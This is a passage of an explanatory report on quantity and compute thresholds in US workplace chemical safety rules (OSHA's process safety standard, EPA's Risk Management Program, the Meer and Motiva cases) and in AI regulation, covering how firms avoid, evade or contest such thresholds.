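# Thresholds and exemptions in workplace hazard standards and in AI regulation

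## How thresholds and exemptions work, and how firms respond to them

A threshold in a safety rule is a number at which a legal duty begins or becomes stricter. An exemption is a clause that removes the duty for a party or activity that meets the threshold. Workplace safety law contains many of both. Its thresholds may be set in pounds of a chemical, micrograms of dust per cubic metre of air, or number of employees. In the United States, much of this law comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that writes and enforces workplace standards under a 1970 act.

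Lawmakers have since used thresholds to regulate advanced AI. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that set reporting requirements for AI models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, count this as the first working example of a "compute threshold". President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by then the European Union had included a compute threshold in its AI law.

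Any threshold leaves some hazards outside the rule and gives firms a reason to move others outside it. The size of both effects depends on much more than the threshold's numerical value.

### The parts of a threshold

A rule for plants that store a toxic chemical might impose duties starting at 10,000 pounds, the figure for ammonia in US process safety rules. The quantity measured is weight, and the level is 10,000 pounds. Whether the rule covers a plant with 8,000 pounds in each of two vessels depends on the unit of account, the thing whose size the regulator compares with the level. The plant is covered if the unit is the site, which holds 16,000 pounds, but not if the unit is the vessel.

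*Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, in the US Code of Federal Regulations, applies its thresholds to a "process", which it defines as any activity that involves such a chemical, including storage and movement around the site. The definition also contains an aggregation rule, which tells the employer what to add together before comparing the total with the threshold. Interconnected vessels count as one process, and so do separate vessels whose location could involve the chemical in a potential release. Two vessels joined by a pipe are therefore counted together, and the plant is covered if their combined contents reach the threshold. If no pipe joins them, an engineer and an inspector can disagree in good faith about whether the vessels' location makes them one process.

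The employer often measures its own inventory. It knows the inventory best, but it also has the most to gain from a low figure.

Under the process safety rules, an employer whose process reaches the threshold must analyse in writing what could go wrong and revalidate that analysis at least every five years. The employer must also keep written operating procedures, retrain operators at least every three years, inspect equipment and investigate near misses. All of these duties begin at 10,000 pounds, so a process with 9,999 pounds is subject to none of them. Retail facilities are exempt at any weight.

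A firm below a threshold may still have a backstop duty, a general obligation with no numerical cutoff. The best-known example in US workplace law is the General Duty Clause, which requires employers to remove any recognized hazard that is causing, or is likely to cause, death or serious injury to their employees. The clause applies to employers in every industry, as the Congressional Research Service's *The OSH Act* notes, although the act excludes the self-employed and, in general, government workers.

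A duty this broad is harder to enforce than a numerical limit. In a letter to a boilermakers' union, OSHA (2003) listed four conditions for a violation: the employer failed to remove a hazard to which its employees were exposed, the hazard was recognized, it was likely to cause death or serious harm, and there was a feasible and useful way to correct it. The agency uses the clause only where no specific standard applies to the hazard. OSHA (1979) explained in an earlier letter that an employer who complies with a specific standard also counts as complying with the clause for the hazards that standard covers.

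The general duty clause therefore covers hazards below some thresholds but not others. It can still apply to a process that holds too little of a chemical to fall under the process safety rules. But if a worker breathes dust at a concentration just under a legal limit, the employer is complying with a specific standard, and the clause ordinarily adds no further duty. According to the National Law Review, OSHA proposed in July 2025 to narrow its use of the clause by no longer applying it to hazards inseparable from inherently risky professional and performance work.

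### The main kinds of threshold

A permissible exposure limit is the highest airborne concentration of a substance to which an employer may lawfully expose a worker, usually averaged over eight hours. The average weights each concentration by the time the worker spends in it:

average = (C₁ × T₁ + C₂ × T₂ + …) ÷ 8

Here C is a concentration and T is the number of hours at that concentration. Four hours at 80 micrograms per cubic metre and four hours at 20 average 50, so a limit of 50 on the average allows four hours at 80.

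Many standards also set an action level below the exposure limit, often at half of it. Once exposure reaches the action level, the employer must start to monitor the air and offer medical checks. This gives the employer warning before exposure reaches the limit, and it phases in the employer's duties instead of imposing them all at once.

Process safety rules apply when the weight of a hazardous chemical in one process reaches its threshold quantity. According to OSHA's guide for employers, *Process Safety Management* (2000), the rules list more than 130 toxic and reactive chemicals, each with its own threshold.

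AI rules mostly count training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. It measures an amount of work and not a speed; Pistillo and colleagues compare it to the distance a car has travelled. For language models the usual estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it trains on. Running a token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations (FLOP), which is under the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵. Training the same model on twice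 as many tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over the threshold.

The estimate is less exact than it looks, because the rule-writer still has to decide which computation to count. Published figures usually cover only the final pre-training run (the long first stage of training on broad data) and leave out test runs and later fine-tuning. The EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Pistillo and colleagues found no agreed standard for what to include. The two-vessel problem raises the same question about which tanks to count together.

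A capability threshold is a described level of dangerous ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards, such as the ability to give an untrained person real help in making a biological weapon. This relates to the harm much more directly than a count of operations does. But ability has no natural unit, so somebody must choose the tests, decide how hard to try to draw the ability out of the model, and judge whether the results match the description.

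### Why regulators draw lines at all

The economic case rests on fixed costs. Bradford (2004), in *Does Size Matter?*, models the cost of a regulation as a fixed part plus a part that grows with the size of the firm or transaction. Learning what a rule requires costs about the same for ten workers as for a thousand. The benefit, though, usually grows with size, since more workers means more people to protect. In the straight-line case, with fixed cost F, further cost a per worker and benefit b per worker, the rule is worth applying only above

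break-even size = F ÷ (b − a)

If a rule costs $50,000 per firm plus $100 per worker and brings $600 of benefit per worker, it breaks even at a firm with 100 workers. Applying it to a smaller firm does more harm than good, even if the rule is good overall. Bradford finds that some exemption is still justified under quite different assumptions about the benefits, as long as there are fixed costs. He also considers tiering, which gives smaller firms lighter duties. Tiering lowers the size below which firms are fully exempt but does not eliminate the full exemption.

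His conclusion weakens once he counts the costs of the exemptions themselves. Firms must find out whether they are exempt, the regulator must police the exemption as well as the rule, and some firms will spend money to get below the threshold. The benefits of a given exemption may or may not exceed these costs.

Numbers also give certainty. An employer can weigh a chemical before ordering more of it. A developer can estimate training compute before the run starts, and outsiders can verify it afterwards, which is a large part of why Pistillo and colleagues favour it. And no agency has enough inspectors to visit everyone, so a line directs them to the places where a visit is likely to matter. (An agency that never visits small plants has created an exemption in practice, whatever the text of the rule.)

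Regulators, however, usually measure a proxy for the risk they care about, such as pounds, payrolls or FLOP. Bradford gives the example of a regulator who wants to exempt light polluters but cannot easily measure discharges. If discharges follow output and output follows sales, an exemption based on sales will pick out roughly the same firms at lower cost, though each of those two relationships introduces some error.

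A rule can cover too many cases or too few. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* (Winter and Bullock, 2024) describes these errors using terms from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer. An overinclusive rule covers cases that its purpose gives no reason to cover, and an underinclusive rule misses cases that its purpose gives reason to cover. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is both, because some people drive safely at 60 and some dangerously at 50, but it is far easier to follow and enforce than an instruction to drive safely. Lowering the limit to 45 would catch more of the dangerous drivers but also more of the safe ones. Only a measure that tracks danger more closely reduces both errors together, and it usually costs more to apply.

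A training compute threshold can also cover a large general-purpose model that turns out to be harmless and miss a much smaller biological design tool that could help someone create a pathogen. In *Why Context, Not Compute, Is the Key to AI Governance*, Frazier and Reddie (2025) object to compute thresholds because small models can do harm in sensitive settings.

Compute also becomes a worse proxy over time. Winter and Bullock point to the cost of training a basic image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test, which fell from $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. A fixed threshold becomes too broad as cheaper computation pushes more ordinary models over it, and too narrow as better training methods make the models below it more capable. Pistillo and colleagues accept most of this, and their conclusion seems right. They would use compute only as a first filter that triggers a closer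 look, and would give the regulator power to change the threshold.

### Coverage gaps and responses

A plant that has always kept 8,000 pounds of a chemical, and still does after a 10,000-pound threshold takes effect, has not responded to the rule. Its chemical is a coverage gap, meaning a hazard that the rule never reached, whether or not anyone changed behaviour to escape it. A plant that cut its stock from 12,000 pounds to 9,900 the month before the rule took effect probably did respond to the rule.

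After an accident, a gap in a rule is easy to confuse with a firm's response to the rule, because in both cases investigators find that the rule did not apply. An investigator can show a gap with the text of the rule and a list of hazards, but showing a response requires some sign of change, such as records from before and after the rule or documents that give the reason. A regulator can close a gap by lowering the threshold or listing more chemicals. If firms are splitting their stocks to stay below the threshold, lowering it mostly encourages them to split their stocks into smaller amounts, so the regulator needs a better rule for adding stocks together.

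Firms that do respond have four broad options.

Firms can respond to a threshold by reducing the hazard. A plant can store less, a factory can install ventilation, and an AI developer can train a smaller model. This is lawful and generally lowers the risk, even when the only motive is to avoid paperwork. However, the risk falls only to the extent that it depends on the quantity the threshold measures. For example, a plant that halves its stock and doubles its deliveries shifts some of the risk from storage to unloading.

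Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, models firms that shrink to become exempt. Such a firm produces less, but it also drops the safeguards, so each unit it still produces does more harm. Suppose a regulated firm makes 150 units with a harm of 2 each, for a total of 300. If it shrinks to 100 units and the harm per unit rises to 4, total harm rises to 400. If the harm per unit rises only to 2.5, total harm falls to 250. Shrinking can therefore be good or bad for everyone else, and Kaplow shows that the incentive to shrink can be too weak as well as too strong.

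A second option is to rearrange the hazard without reducing it. A company can divide its stock between two unconnected stores or split itself into two small companies. An employer can rotate workers through a dusty job so that each worker's eight-hour average exposure stays under the limit, without reducing the dust. A developer can train several models below the compute threshold and combine their outputs. These arrangements are lawful unless an aggregation rule or an express ban covers them. The total risk usually stays about the same, but there are exceptions. For example, two stores far enough apart cannot fail together, so separating them makes the worst possible accident smaller.

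Reorganisation can even favour safety when firms do it to comply with a rule. In an example of Bradford's, five small firms would each pay 100 to comply with a rule that brings a benefit of 90 per firm, so exempting them seems clearly justified if they stay separate. If they merged, they would pay 350 in total for a benefit of 450, and the benefit would still exceed the cost if the merger itself cost 50.

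Avoidance usually means that a firm reduces or rearranges its activities to fall outside a rule. Evasion means escaping a rule that does apply, typically by falsifying the measurement. For example, an employer might hang the air sampler in a clean corner, or an AI developer might report fewer computing operations than it ran. Falsification is unlawful and leaves the hazard unchanged. It also corrupts the records a regulator would need to learn that the limit is too high, so it can cause harm even after it stops.

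Last, a firm can argue to the agency or a court for a favourable reading of the text. It might argue that its vessels are not one process, or that its product is exempt. Making the argument is lawful and changes nothing physical, but a firm that loses may have been in breach all along. If the firm wins, the same reading applies to every firm in the same position, which leaves a gap in coverage. Winter and Bullock describe an extreme case from copyright law. A 1992 US statute imposed royalties on digital recording devices, but its definitions left out recordings stored on computer hard drives. When record companies sued the maker of an early MP3 player, the court followed the text, while acknowledging that any manufacturer could now avoid the statute by passing the music through a computer.

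### Bunching

Researchers can sometimes detect firms' responses to a threshold without observing what happens inside them, by looking for bunching. Bunching means that unusually many firms, sites or products are just below the threshold and unusually few are just above it. To measure it, researchers fit a smooth curve to the size distribution away from the threshold, extend the curve across the threshold, and count how many more firms are just below the threshold than the curve predicts.

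Kleven (2016), in *Bunching*, distinguishes kinks, where the slope of the available choices changes, from notches, where their level jumps. A threshold that brings a fixed compliance cost creates a notch, because a firm that exceeds it by even one unit pays the whole cost at once. Firms that would otherwise be slightly above the threshold do better to stay at it, but much larger firms do not, since they would give up too much output. In Kaplow's model, the most productive firms accept regulation, those in the middle cluster at the exemption level, and the least productive are below it anyway.

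When firms cluster just below a threshold, that is good evidence that the threshold changed something, and usually better evidence than firms' stated motives. But the clustering shows little about what changed, because it looks the same whether firms made real reductions, split into smaller companies or filed false reports. Firms that win a favourable interpretation of the rule need not appear in the cluster at all, since they can stay as large as they like.

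## Chemical quantity thresholds in US process safety rules

OSHA adopted its Process Safety Management standard in 1992, after a series of chemical plant disasters around the world. Such accidents are rare, but a single one can kill many people, so the standard covers plants that hold enough of a dangerous chemical to cause one. The threshold is set by weight, and an employer can usually change how much of a chemical it keeps on site more easily than it can change the plant's chemistry or location.

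### What counts towards the threshold

Appendix A of the standard lists toxic and reactive chemicals, and the more dangerous ones tend to have lower thresholds. The threshold is 10,000 pounds for anhydrous ammonia (the pure form, common in industrial refrigeration), 1,500 pounds for chlorine and 100 pounds for phosgene, which armies used as a weapon in the First World War.

Flammable substances can be covered without being listed individually. The Code of Federal Regulations covers any process with at least 10,000 pounds, on site in one location, of a highly flammable gas or of a liquid with a flashpoint below 100 °F. The flashpoint is the lowest temperature at which a liquid gives off enough vapour to ignite. The rules exempt retailers, flammable liquids in many unpressurised tanks, and fuel that a workplace burns only for its own needs, such as propane for heating.

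*Compliance Directive for the Process Safety Management Of Highly Hazardous Chemicals standard* (Keith, 2024) passes on to Alaska's state inspectors OSHA's current enforcement manual, which explains how to count chemicals toward the thresholds. If Appendix A lists a chemical at a particular concentration, only material at or above that concentration counts. If it gives no concentration, the employer applies a "One Percent Test" and generally counts the chemical wherever it makes up at least one per cent of a mixture. Only the weight of the chemical itself is counted, so 100,000 pounds of a mixture that is 2 per cent hazardous chemical adds 2,000 pounds to the total. The standard applies to anyone who manufactures explosives, in any amount.

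The manual also rules out adding up quantities over time. A process reaches the threshold if it holds that much at any one moment, regardless of how much passes through it in a year. A plant could use 200,000 pounds of ammonia a year, in loads of 5,000 pounds, without ever reaching the 10,000-pound threshold.

Coverage does not depend on how likely a release is. An employer with excellent equipment and a spotless record is treated the same as a careless one with the same amount of the same chemical. This keeps the test simple, but an employer cannot leave the standard by making a release less likely. It has to hold less of the chemical, divide it up or switch to another one.

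### Duties that begin at the threshold

An employer that reaches the threshold must comply with every provision of the standard. The employer must first compile a file on the process that covers how toxic and corrosive the chemicals are, how they react, the largest stock it intends to hold, the safe limits for temperature and pressure, and the design of the equipment. A team then carries out a written hazard analysis. The team may use a checklist, or a more demanding method such as a hazard and operability study, in which engineers examine the plant piece by piece to find how each part could depart from its intended operation. At least one member must be an employee with experience of that process. The employer must resolve the team's recommendations and keep the analysis for as long as the process exists.

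Other duties last as long as the plant runs. Before changing the chemicals, equipment or procedures, the employer must assess in writing how the change would affect safety, unless the change only replaces a part with an equivalent one. The employer must also issue permits for welding near the process, examine the safety records of maintenance contractors, certify every year that its operating procedures are current, and audit its own compliance at least every three years.

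A process with 10,000 pounds of ammonia triggers the same provisions as one with a million. This is the notch described earlier, where a plant takes on the full cost of compliance as soon as it reaches the threshold. A plant with 11,000 pounds can avoid all of these duties by removing a little over 1,000 pounds, while a plant with 200,000 would have to redesign its operation. If firms respond to the threshold, most of the response should therefore come from plants that were only slightly above it. A plant that drops below the threshold no longer has to review later changes to its equipment, even though it may still hold 9,900 pounds of ammonia, which could kill someone.

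### A large tank kept partly empty

A Colorado safety firm asked OSHA whether the threshold refers to the amount a system contains or the amount it could contain. Its example was an ammonia tank that could hold 20,000 pounds but was kept at only 5,000, connected to a distribution system that could hold another 2,000. OSHA (1994) answered in a letter dated 1 June that the threshold refers to the actual contents, so a process that could hold the threshold quantity but never does falls outside the standard.

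If the company in the example follows its plan, its process will hold at most 7,000 pounds. A delivery of 3,000 pounds at that point would bring the total to exactly 10,000, and the whole standard would apply. The tank would still have plenty of room, so only the company's purchasing and filling practices keep the process below the threshold. (The letter describes an uncovered process as one that never holds "more than" the threshold amount, which is slightly imprecise because the standard also applies at exactly that amount.)

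OSHA therefore requires an employer who limits its stock to stay out of the standard to have an effective control programme and be ready to show that the process is outside the standard at all times. The agency left the format to the employer but said it expected documents on past as well as current operations, so an inventory reading from the morning of an inspection would not be enough.

But OSHA seldom sees this proof. The manual circulated by Keith confirms that employers do not have to register covered plants with the agency or notify it of them, so an employer who concludes that its plant is below the threshold need not tell anyone. An inspector learns of that conclusion only by visiting, perhaps after an accident. The records may be missing by then, or the employer may have made an honest mistake about how much ammonia was in the pipes.

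A threshold based on capacity would be much easier to check, because an inspector could read the tank's capacity from its nameplate. But it would also cover plants with a large old tank and very little ammonia, and it would give them no reason to keep the amount low. Under OSHA's reading, employers have a reason to hold less, but inspectors have to rely on the employers' records.

### One process or two

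The rule for adding together the quantities in separate vessels can determine whether the standard covers a plant. Suppose a food plant has two refrigeration systems, each with 6,000 pounds of ammonia.

Two systems that each hold 6,000 pounds of ammonia count as one process with 12,000 pounds if a pipe joins them, or if they stand so close together that a fire or rupture at one could release the ammonia in the other. The standard then applies, because the total is above the 10,000-pound threshold. If no pipe joins the systems and they stand at opposite ends of a large site, they count as two processes. Neither reaches 10,000 pounds, so the plant has no duties under the standard, even though it holds the same total amount of ammonia.

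Whether separating the plant's ammonia system makes it safer depends partly on what happens to its safeguards. Suppose the joined system has a 1 per cent chance each year of losing all 12,000 pounds of its ammonia, for an expected loss of 120 pounds a year. If two separate systems of 6,000 pounds each have the same 1 per cent chance, the expected loss is still 120 pounds. The chance of some release nearly doubles, but the worst single release falls by half. That may be an improvement, since a cloud half the size can harm far fewer people. Now suppose the employer, no longer covered by the standard, also stops its inspections and retraining, and each system's chance of failure rises to 1.5 per cent. The expected loss becomes 180 pounds a year. The separation still limits the worst single release, but a 6,000-pound release is now about three times as likely as the 12,000-pound release was.

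OSHA did not overlook this possibility when it wrote the standard. It suggested it. Appendix C, which contains advice and no binding duties, recommends that employers first try to reduce their stock and, if they cannot, consider dispersing it to several locations on the site. The locations should be ones where a release at one would not cause a release at another. SAFTENG's *Is “dispersal of inventory” an accepted method to maintain inventories BELOW PSM/RMP*, an article for safety managers, gives the short answer to the question in its title as yes. (PSM is the OSHA standard and RMP a parallel programme of the Environmental Protection Agency.)

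It is hard to decide how far apart materials must be to count as separate processes, because the definition of a process gives no minimum distance. OSHA's 1994 enforcement directive addressed when dispersed materials count as a single process and which techniques employers should use to work out adequate distances. OSHA cancelled that directive when the current manual took effect in January 2024, but carried its existing enforcement policies over into the manual. An engineer could calculate how far the heat of a fire or the fragments of a burst vessel would travel, but the result depends on which accident the engineer assumes. The employer makes this judgement first, and has a financial interest in a short distance.

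Low-charge ammonia refrigeration can both reduce the quantity of ammonia and arrange what remains in a way that is favourable under the threshold rules. In a conventional cold store, pumps in a central machinery room send liquid ammonia through long pipes to the coolers. Low-charge designs use much less liquid ammonia, often by replacing the central plant with small self-contained units on the roof, each serving one part of the building.

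Suppose a warehouse replaces a 15,000-pound system with 20 units of 300 pounds each. Its new total of 6,000 pounds is below the threshold even if an inspector counts every unit together. The hazard has shrunk, whatever the owner's reason for buying the units. A larger warehouse with 40 such units would hold 12,000 pounds, and its coverage under the rules would depend on whether the units share pipes or stand close enough for one release to involve several of them. A salesman could truthfully describe both installations as a way to avoid the process safety rules.

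### Facilities that left the EPA programme

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs a parallel scheme, the Risk Management Program, which dates from 1996 and is based on the Clean Air Act. OSHA's standard protects workers, while EPA's program is also meant to protect people outside the facility. Like OSHA's standard, it applies to processes that hold more than a threshold quantity of a listed substance, and the threshold for ammonia is 10,000 pounds under both.

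EPA's programme covers only processes that exceed a quantity threshold, and it sorts them into three tiers. According to National Law Review's *EPA Proposes to Revise RMP Regulations (Again)* (2026), the lightest duties (Program 1) apply to processes with no recent accident that caused specified harm off the site and no school, hospital or other public place within reach of a worst-case release. The heaviest (Program 3) apply to processes that do not qualify for Program 1 and are either in certain industries or subject to OSHA's standard. All other covered processes fall into Program 2. A plant's location and accident history therefore affect its duties under EPA's programme, but not under OSHA's standard.

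EPA also keeps a register, so there is a record when a facility leaves the program. According to EPA's *Updating RMP if substance no longer held in excess of threshold quantity*, a facility whose only covered process falls to the threshold or below must deregister within six months. A facility that still has other covered processes must submit a revised plan instead. To deregister, the owner or operator either fills in a form or signs a letter that includes the date the facility stopped being covered.

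EPA's one-page *Risk Management Program De-registration Form* (2013) has boxes for four reasons: the facility reduced its inventory of all regulated substances below the threshold quantities, it no longer uses any regulated substance, it has closed, or "other", with a line for an explanation.

When a facility ticks the box for reduced inventory, that is evidence that its inventory fell below the threshold, but much weaker evidence that the threshold caused the reduction or that the reduction made anyone safer.

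Plants could tick the same box for quite different reasons. One might redesign its process to need half as much chlorine. Another might divide its chlorine between two distant buildings, so that each process falls below the threshold while the total stays the same. A third might lose its biggest customer, cut production and no longer need a full tank. EPA's register would show three identical departures. The box for ending all use of regulated substances doesn't prove a safer design either, since a plant might have switched to a harmless chemical or to a dangerous one that EPA does not list.

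A plant might also stay below a threshold by taking smaller, more frequent deliveries. If it uses 120,000 pounds of a chemical a year, it needs six deliveries of 20,000 pounds, or 15 deliveries of 8,000 pounds to stay below a 10,000-pound threshold. Each delivery puts a truck on the road and requires a worker to connect and disconnect a hose, which can cause a leak. The worst possible accident in the plant's tank becomes smaller, but the risk during transport and unloading may grow. This might benefit the plant's neighbours while putting people along the delivery route at greater risk.

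Some of that chemical may not count towards EPA's threshold, because the programme exempts storage incidental to transportation. Mondaq's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback Of Chemical Safety Requirements*, a law firm's note, describes the scope of this exemption as uncertain for companies that transport chemicals. The scope matters for a loaded railcar on a siding near the plant that will use the chemical.

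A signed form with one box ticked doesn't give EPA enough information to tell these histories apart. EPA would also need the total stock on the site before and after the change, the number of processes that shared it, and the number of deliveries.

The Department of Homeland Security used a more demanding exit procedure in its Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, a security programme that lapsed in July 2023 when Congress did not renew it. The programme covered facilities that terrorists might attack or steal from, and its list had more than 300 chemicals. According to Chemical Facility Security News (2022), a specialist blog, a facility usually started the exit process by reporting a change in its stock. The department ran the new figures through the same risk assessment that had brought the facility into the programme. If the result was low enough, as the blog's author understood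 the procedure, an inspector then visited the site to confirm the change.

The same blog discussed the suggestion that facilities left more to avoid regulation than to reduce risk. A site visit can partly answer that question by exposing a false report. An inspector who finds an empty storage room can confirm that the chemical is gone from it, but not that the total hazard has fallen. The company may have moved the stock to another of its sites or arranged for a supplier to hold it and deliver more often.

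### Accidents and duties below the threshold

The best evidence on whether it is dangerous for plants to drop out of the rules' coverage would compare accident rates at similar plants just below and just above the threshold. The agencies' own records are poorly suited to this, because OSHA has no register of covered plants, and plants below EPA's threshold do not file the plan in which covered plants report their accidents. The records also cannot show whether plants cluster just below the threshold, because those plants are missing from them. Researchers could do better with the chemical inventories that sites file every year with state and local emergency planners under a separate 1986 law, because for many toxic chemicals that requirement starts at a much lower weight.

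EPA's published accident figures exclude accidents that happen at a facility after it deregisters. Accidents reportable under its programme fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, and according to Mondaq, EPA cites the decline as evidence that the older rules worked well enough. Part of the decline may come from plants leaving the programme, but the totals alone are not enough to determine how much.

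A plant with 9,000 pounds of ammonia is still subject to OSHA's General Duty Clause and to a clause of the same name in the Clean Air Act. The Clean Air Act clause has no minimum quantity and, as Mondaq's *EPA Finalizes Rule Clarifying “Applicable Requirements” Under Title V Program* explains, requires owners and operators to identify the hazards of accidental releases and take steps to prevent them.

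Under these duties, an inspector has more to prove. An OSHA inspector can cite a plant with 10,000 pounds simply for lacking a hazard analysis, but at a plant with 9,000 pounds the inspector has to prove that the hazard exists. That is easiest when something is visibly wrong, such as a corroded pipe, or when an accident has already happened. Many of the process safety standard's requirements are meant to find problems before they become visible or cause an accident.

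The Clean Air Act clause also will not appear in a plant's main air pollution permit, where regulators collect the other requirements that apply to the plant. On 25 September 2026 EPA published a final rule confirming that these permits do not implement the clause. The agency presented this as its long-standing view, and the duty itself remains in force.

### EPA's 2026 proposal

EPA has rewritten the duties that apply above the threshold several times in a decade. According to Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*, the Obama administration added requirements in 2017, the first Trump administration removed many of them in 2019, and the Biden administration restored and extended them in 2024. On 10 February 2026, EPA administrator Lee Zeldin signed *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposal to reverse much of the 2024 rule.

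EPA's proposal would mostly reduce the requirements for facilities that exceed the threshold quantities. National Law Review does not list changes to the thresholds themselves among the main changes. EPA would drop or narrow the requirement for outside audits after accidents, withdraw several employee rights to report hazards and stop dangerous work, and no longer require facilities to give the public chemical hazard information on request. EPA estimates that the proposal would save more than $230 million a year, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's summary, *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026).

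Lower costs above the threshold would give facilities less reason to get below it. EPA also wants to withdraw the 2024 rule's requirement that refineries and chemical manufacturers in the programme's strictest tier study safer technologies and alternatives, which can include using less of a dangerous substance or replacing it. Some of these facilities must also put at least one practicable safeguard in place. EPA would instead require only an initial study for new processes in that tier, but would apply this to every industry. It argues that such studies work best while engineers are still designing the plant.

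That argument has some force, since moving a tank on a drawing costs almost nothing. But the existing plants hold the large stocks. A threshold gives a plant with 12,000 pounds a strong reason to reduce its stock and a plant with 500,000 pounds hardly any. The duty to study alternatives applies to both plants, and withdrawing it would weaken the programme's influence over the largest hazards.

Spencer Fane reported on 7 August 2026 that the comment period had closed in May with about 31,000 comments. It said EPA was still reviewing the proposal and would likely issue a final rule late in the year. Until EPA does, the existing rules still apply. Under those rules, facilities must comply with many of the 2024 requirements, including the study of safer technologies, by 10 May 2027.

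## Tanks and retailers exempted from the process safety standard

OSHA's process safety standard has exempted retail facilities and flammable liquids in unpressurised storage tanks since 1992. The tank exemption has no size limit, so a plant can hold millions of pounds of flammable liquid without having any duties under the standard. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), an independent federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but cannot write or enforce rules, has been asking OSHA to change the tank exemption for more than twenty years. It later asked OSHA to tighten the retail exemption too.

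### What the tank exemption covers

The clause exempts "flammable liquids stored in atmospheric tanks or transferred" if they are "kept below their normal boiling point without benefit of chilling or refrigeration". An atmospheric tank is designed to work at no more than half a pound per square inch above the pressure of the surrounding air. Most of the big round tanks at refineries and fuel terminals are atmospheric.

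According to *The Need for Process Safety Management Regulatory Reform* (Johnson, 2024), OSHA originally made the exemption for two reasons. It thought these liquids were less likely to cause a catastrophe than the other chemicals it was regulating, and its older standard on flammable liquids already applied to them.

That judgement has a reasonable, if limited, basis in physics. Propane stored as a liquid under pressure turns to vapour as soon as it escapes, and the cloud can drift and explode. Gasoline below its boiling point mostly runs out as a liquid and forms a pool, which is more likely to burn than to explode. A liquid that needs refrigeration to stay below its boiling point behaves more like propane if it leaks, so the standard still covers it.

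The clause does not mention tanks that feed other equipment. The standard defines interconnected vessels as a single process, so a storage tank piped to a mixing vessel could fall under either the exemption or that definition. In January 1993 OSHA told a lawyer for flavour and fragrance manufacturers that the exemption applied only to tanks not connected to a process.

Suppose a factory has 9,000 pounds of solvent in its mixing vessels and 500,000 pounds in an atmospheric tank piped to them. OSHA interprets the standard as counting all 509,000 pounds, so the whole standard would apply. If the tank were excluded, the remaining 9,000 pounds would be too little for the standard to apply.

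### The Meer decision

Meer Corporation made botanical extracts for the food and drug industries in North Bergen, New Jersey. It stored more than 10,000 pounds of methanol and ethanol in atmospheric tanks. OSHA cited the company in January 1995 and proposed penalties of $30,500, mostly for violations of the process safety standard. Meer contested the citations before the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), an independent body that hears such disputes.

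In OSHRC's *Secretary of Labor v. Meer Corporation*, Judge Richard DeBenedetto dismissed the process safety charges because OSHA had not proved that the tanks were connected to a process. One inspector testified that hard piping carried the alcohol into the extraction equipment. The other said that workers attached a rubber hose when they needed to fill a kettle, and OSHA had no evidence that the hose stayed on while the batch was mixing. An OSHA official who had helped draft the standard agreed that carrying alcohol across the plant in a drum would not connect the tank to the process, and the judge saw no logical difference between the drum and a temporary hose.

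The judge acknowledged that this was enough to decide the case, but he also considered the text of the exemption, which contains no condition about connections. OSHA had added one in its letters and guidelines, but it fit poorly with the standard's definition of a process, which includes storage alone. The judge held that the wording was too vague to warn Meer that it had to comply. He reasoned that an agency cannot punish an employer under a rule the agency meant to write but did not.

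A single judge's decision does not bind the commission's other judges unless the commission reviews it. OSHA could have appealed, or brought a better-prepared case against another company, but it applied the decision nationwide. Miles (1997), in *Coverage of Stored Flammables Under the Process Safety Management Standard*, told OSHA's regional offices that the agency would not appeal because the text of the standard supported the judge's decision. Until OSHA revised the standard, inspectors would not count liquid in atmospheric storage tanks, even connected ones, toward the contents of a process.

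Miles still allowed some enforcement. Inspectors could count liquid that was "not actually in storage" and use the General Duty Clause where they could document a serious risk to workers. He expected employers to fight any such citation in court, so he required inspectors to involve the agency's lawyers early.

Nothing in the decision suggests that Meer had arranged its tanks or hoses to escape the standard. It won an argument about the text, and OSHA then issued a memo applying the same reading to every plant with similar tanks. Other firms could then escape the standard deliberately, for example by keeping their solvent in an atmospheric tank and drawing off less than 10,000 pounds at a time. OSHA keeps no register of covered plants, so it has no easy way to find out how many have done so.

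### Spent acid at the Motiva refinery

Motiva Enterprises stored used sulfuric acid in atmospheric tanks at its refinery in Delaware City, Delaware. Sulfuric acid does not burn, but used acid from a refinery contains small amounts of light hydrocarbons, which can evaporate and form a flammable mixture above the liquid.

On 17 July 2001 a crew was repairing a catwalk above the tanks when a spark from their work ignited vapour leaking from a corroded tank. The explosion killed one worker and injured eight. About 1.1 million gallons of acid spilled, and about 99,000 gallons of it reached the Delaware River.

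Motiva considered the tank exempt under the Meer decision, according to CSB's *Staff Evaluation Summaries* (2013). CSB concluded that the accident probably would not have happened if the company had followed good process safety practice, which includes inspecting equipment for corrosion and reviewing changes before making them. In August 2002, CSB recommended that OSHA cover atmospheric tanks connected to a process with at least 10,000 pounds of a flammable substance.

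According to CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2023), OSHA replied in April 2003 that Motiva's tank was a process tank, not a storage tank, so the exemption had never applied to it. OSHA had considered citing Motiva under the process safety standard but decided against it for legal reasons it did not describe.

OSHA argued that Motiva had misread the standard, and used this as a reason not to revise it. That would make enforcement the remedy, but if Motiva's reading was correct, only a revision could close the gap that the accident exposed. OSHA never tested its own reading with a citation. Instead, it promised its inspectors a new directive on process tanks, which in 2004 it expected to finish in six to nine months. It gave the same estimate in August 2012. The current enforcement manual took effect in January 2024.

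Motiva relied on a favourable reading that another company had won four years earlier. It does not appear to have altered the tank to qualify for the exemption.

In January 2009, another connected atmospheric tank became over-pressurised at the Silver Eagle refinery in Utah. Naphtha, a light petroleum liquid, escaped and caught fire, seriously burning four people. CSB told OSHA in 2014 that the refinery had switched to a more volatile material without formally reviewing the change.

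### A gasoline overflow in Puerto Rico

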